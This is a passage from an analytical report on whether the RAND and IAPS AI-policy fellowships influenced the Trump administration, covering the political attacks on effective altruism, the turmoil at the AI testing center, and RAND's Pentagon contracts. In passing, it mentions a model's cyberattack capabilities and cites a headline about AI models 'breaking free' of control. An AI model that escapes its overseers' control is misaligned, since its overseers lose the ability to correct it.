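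RAND has not claimed credit for the Action Plan's provision on chip location. A RAND spokesperson quoted in the September 2025 Fox News article *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* listed AI evaluations, secure data centers, energy, cybersecurity and biosecurity as the parts of the plan on which RAND had done analysis, but not chip location. RAND's participation on energy is on record because Mahmood and colleagues answered the government's request for ideas. Their submission was one of thousands, however, and there is no testimony about what it changed.

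A 2026 national security memorandum directed security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to test their systems and protect their "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Dave Banerjee, the IAPS fellow who wrote about secret loyalties, had argued that policymakers neglected integrity. The similar wording doesn't show that the IAPS report influenced the memorandum, because confidentiality, integrity and availability are standard terms in information security, and a government lawyer would have used them anyway.

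The Action Plan did not create a rule on chip location either. In 2026, Avellar was still comparing ways for the export control bureau to find out where chips had gone.

### Fellows in government posts

Few fellows or alumni are publicly known to have held US executive-branch posts in 2025 or 2026. The clearest case is Fabio Garcia, a 2026 IAPS fellow whose biography lists a current role in the Marine Corps, though the fellowship did not place him there. Christopher Covino, from the 2024 cohort, had been due to work at a federal agency, but by 2026 he was co-writing a memo for IAPS.

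RAND and IAPS both say that alumni have gone into government. IAPS says so on its recruitment page, but the employers it names are all outside government, including RAND, the Institute for Progress and the Future of Life Institute. RAND's 2025 listing included government bodies but did not identify the alumni or give dates, so some of them may have joined under Biden and left when his term ended.

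The evidence is better for people moving from government into fellowships than for the reverse. Yvette Bourcicot had been a senior Army official before joining the 2026 IAPS cohort, and several other Senior Fellows had also left government jobs. A change of administration puts many experienced officials out of work at once, and a paid three-month fellowship is a sensible option for some of them.

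Advisory work is just as hard to trace. IAPS says that Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, who mentors its fellows, has written policy reports for the White House, but does not say when or for which president.

Ben Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that the Trump administration has also borrowed AI experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but he did not name any. There is no central register of these assignments, so a RAND researcher could be working in a federal office without appearing on any public list. An official who once held a fellowship funded by Dustin Moskovitz also has less reason to publicize it than before.

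### The attacks on donors and effective altruism

In 2023, critics mainly objected that Moskovitz might profit from policies his grantees supported. More recent attacks have been about his politics and beliefs.

In its 2026 report *The $43 Billion Machine*, the Bull Moose Project, a Republican campaign group, says that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given $3.9 billion in grants. The group puts political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats, and accuses Moskovitz and other donors of supporting "captive think tanks." Moskovitz is an easy target for a Republican group because he pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

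The donations are a fair reason to ask whether his grants have a partisan purpose, but they do not show that a grantee's research has one. IAPS has recommended tighter chip controls on China, which many Republicans also want.

Other conservative outlets have criticized the wider network. In September 2026, Crozier reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that Anthropic's allies were backing organizations that warn about AI. Stan reported the same month that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the network's donors, had acknowledged that the name effective altruism carries "a lot of baggage."

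Senior defense officials then joined the attacks on effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" from a mid-September post by the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the military. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian." These officials attacked the movement without naming RAND or IAPS.

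Forlini presents the campaign as a way to discredit fears about AI before they turn into legislation. The campaign does not seem to have calmed the public. In a Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

A year earlier, similar criticism of RAND had targeted Matheny personally. Fox News called him a leader of the effective altruism movement who could become a force against Trump's AI agenda. An unnamed former Defense Department official told the outlet that Matheny had set out to "infiltrate" think tanks, government offices and contractors with people who shared his fears about AI.

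The article's best evidence was a speech Matheny gave to an effective altruism forum in 2017, when he ran the intelligence agencies' research office. He said there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit within government positions" for effective altruists, and that even fairly junior jobs could carry great influence. He also recommended working at contractors and think tanks to influence government from outside.

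The speech shows that Matheny saw junior posts as a route to influence long before RAND trained anyone to fill them. But it was career advice to effective altruists, and it does not show that RAND chose fellows for their beliefs six years later. The former official named no one whom Matheny had placed. Matheny also spoke at a public forum, which would be unlikely if he were beginning an infiltration.

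RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wanted a wide range of views and was interested in "encouraging talented young people to embrace public service." The spokesperson also said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI. That is probably true of RAND as a whole, since most of its staff work on other things, but it is less convincing as a description of Matheny, who has said he hopes to reduce the risk of human extinction.

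The spokesperson also said Matheny had "no role" in writing Biden's order, and that RAND's researchers had given technical help when policymakers asked. Matheny reportedly acknowledged in 2023 that RAND had helped with the drafting. Both accounts could be true, because he could have left the work to Jeff Alstott. RAND added that it was committed to helping the Trump administration shape policy. It did not repudiate its donors, and Coefficient Giving still appears among them for the fiscal year that ended that month.

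### Testing returns

While its officials mocked fears of AI catastrophe, the administration was expanding its power to check and restrict AI models. It changed course in the spring of 2026 because the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to carry out cyberattacks alarmed the White House.

*The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that in May officials considered a plan for the government to review the most advanced models for 90 days before release. Trump weakened the plan after David Sacks, a technology investor who had been his AI adviser, and several industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay would help China catch up.

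By the test applied to RAND, this is a much stronger case of influence than any known for the think tanks. Identifiable people objected to a proposal, and the president then moved toward their position. The earlier plan gives some idea of what the government might have done without them. Sacks also had advantages that a former fellow with a well-argued memo lacks: he had direct access to Trump and co-chaired the president's science council, whose other members included Mark Zuckerberg and the investor Marc Andreessen.

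In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to the withdrawal of its two most advanced models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. Matheny and Alstott had argued for licensing in the 2023 debate, but Biden's order left it out, and an administration hostile to effective altruism later introduced something similar. This resemblance is not evidence of RAND's influence, since three years had passed and Mythos gave officials a separate reason to act.

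In August, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc."

The testing center was poorly equipped to run such a program. In April the administration had picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead it, then gave the job to Chris Fall. Fall resigned in July after three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

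Control of the center was moving to the White House. In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same story, called the center "tiny" and said it had stopped publishing its research.

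Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The IAPS memo that Covino co-wrote had proposed a larger role on AI for Clayton's office, but that role was collecting and sharing intelligence, not running a task force of senior politicians.

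A small center with no permanent head probably needs technical help from outside researchers. But if it no longer publishes its findings, fellows at RAND or IAPS have less to build on. Analysts with contacts at Commerce may also find that the White House now makes the relevant decisions.

### Contracts, access and posts

RAND is not publicly known to have lost any federal contract over its donors or its president's views. In early July 2026 the Pentagon awarded the National Defense Research Institute, one of RAND's federally funded centers, a task order worth about $452 million. The total could reach about $986 million if the department uses all its options, according to ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, which reprints the Pentagon's notice.

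The order covers research, modeling and war games. The institute's previous contract, awarded in 2021, was worth up to $417 million over five years, according to GovCon Wire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis*. The new order is worth about 8 percent more, which is less than inflation over the period, but its options could more than double its value.

The Pentagon committed no money at the time of the award, so these figures are what RAND could earn, not what it has received. The notice also gives a completion date of August 1, 2026, only weeks after the award. That date is either a mistake or the end of a first stage, since RAND could not sensibly spend $452 million on studies in a month.

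The award also came two months before the September attacks, so it is not evidence that RAND's contracts survived them. But the Pentagon gave RAND the work ten months after Fox News' article about Matheny, even though his links to effective altruism were already known in Washington. RAND also continued to receive smaller orders. HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists one from January 2026, worth up to $950,000, to inform decisions about space-based missile interceptors.

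The Pentagon's contracts with RAND do not fund the fellowship, which relies on gifts. Military officials who commission a war game from RAND may have no interest in its views on AI regulation. The contracts are therefore good evidence that the Pentagon still values RAND, but they reveal little about the influence of CAST, the center that hosts its fellows.

RAND has adapted its language. Its National Security Research Division now calls its client the "Department of War" and advertises work on homeland defense, border security and preparing for war between great powers. This does not show that RAND has changed its conclusions, since a contractor has good reason to use the name its largest customer prefers.

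RAND's apparent pause in recruiting fellows is harder to interpret. Political pressure may have caused it, but the September 2026 attacks did not, because CAST's recruitment section had already left out the fellowship in July. RAND was also hiring residents on longer terms then, so the pause looks more like a change in staffing than a retreat.

IAPS has less to lose than RAND because it has no comparable federal contracts. It is not publicly known to have answered the September attacks. It calls itself nonpartisan and says its work helps policymakers "protect innovation" while managing the risks. It took applications for its largest fellowship cohort yet while defense officials were denouncing the movement that provides much of its funding.

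### Closed doors or continued demand?

Ties to Moskovitz and effective altruism may now keep people out of government. Some officials who control jobs and budgets are hostile to those ties. Burns's brief selection could be an example, though he came from an AI company, not a think tank, and The Daily Signal withdrew its statement that he would leave the testing center. According to Basu, people inside the AI companies fear that warnings about catastrophic risk will come to be seen as opposition to Trump. If that happens, a fellowship associated with those warnings could hurt a former fellow's chances of a political appointment.

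The other reading is that an administration that wants to test AI models and trace chips still needs people who know how, and cannot be too choosy about where they trained. RAND's new contract and Trump's use of the personnel law support this reading, but neither involves a fellow.

Each reading is probably right about a different kind of job. Political appointees have to be acceptable to the White House, so a link to Moskovitz must now be a handicap for them. Career officials and contract managers care more about whether someone can do the work, and have more protection from politics. This would explain how the Pentagon could hire RAND in July and denounce effective altruism in September without anybody there seeing a contradiction.

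On that view, IAPS is more exposed than RAND, which has decades of contracts with offices that depend on its studies. IAPS mostly offers uncommissioned advice, so its influence depends on officials being willing to read it. They could stop at any time without cancelling a contract, which would make the loss of influence harder to see.
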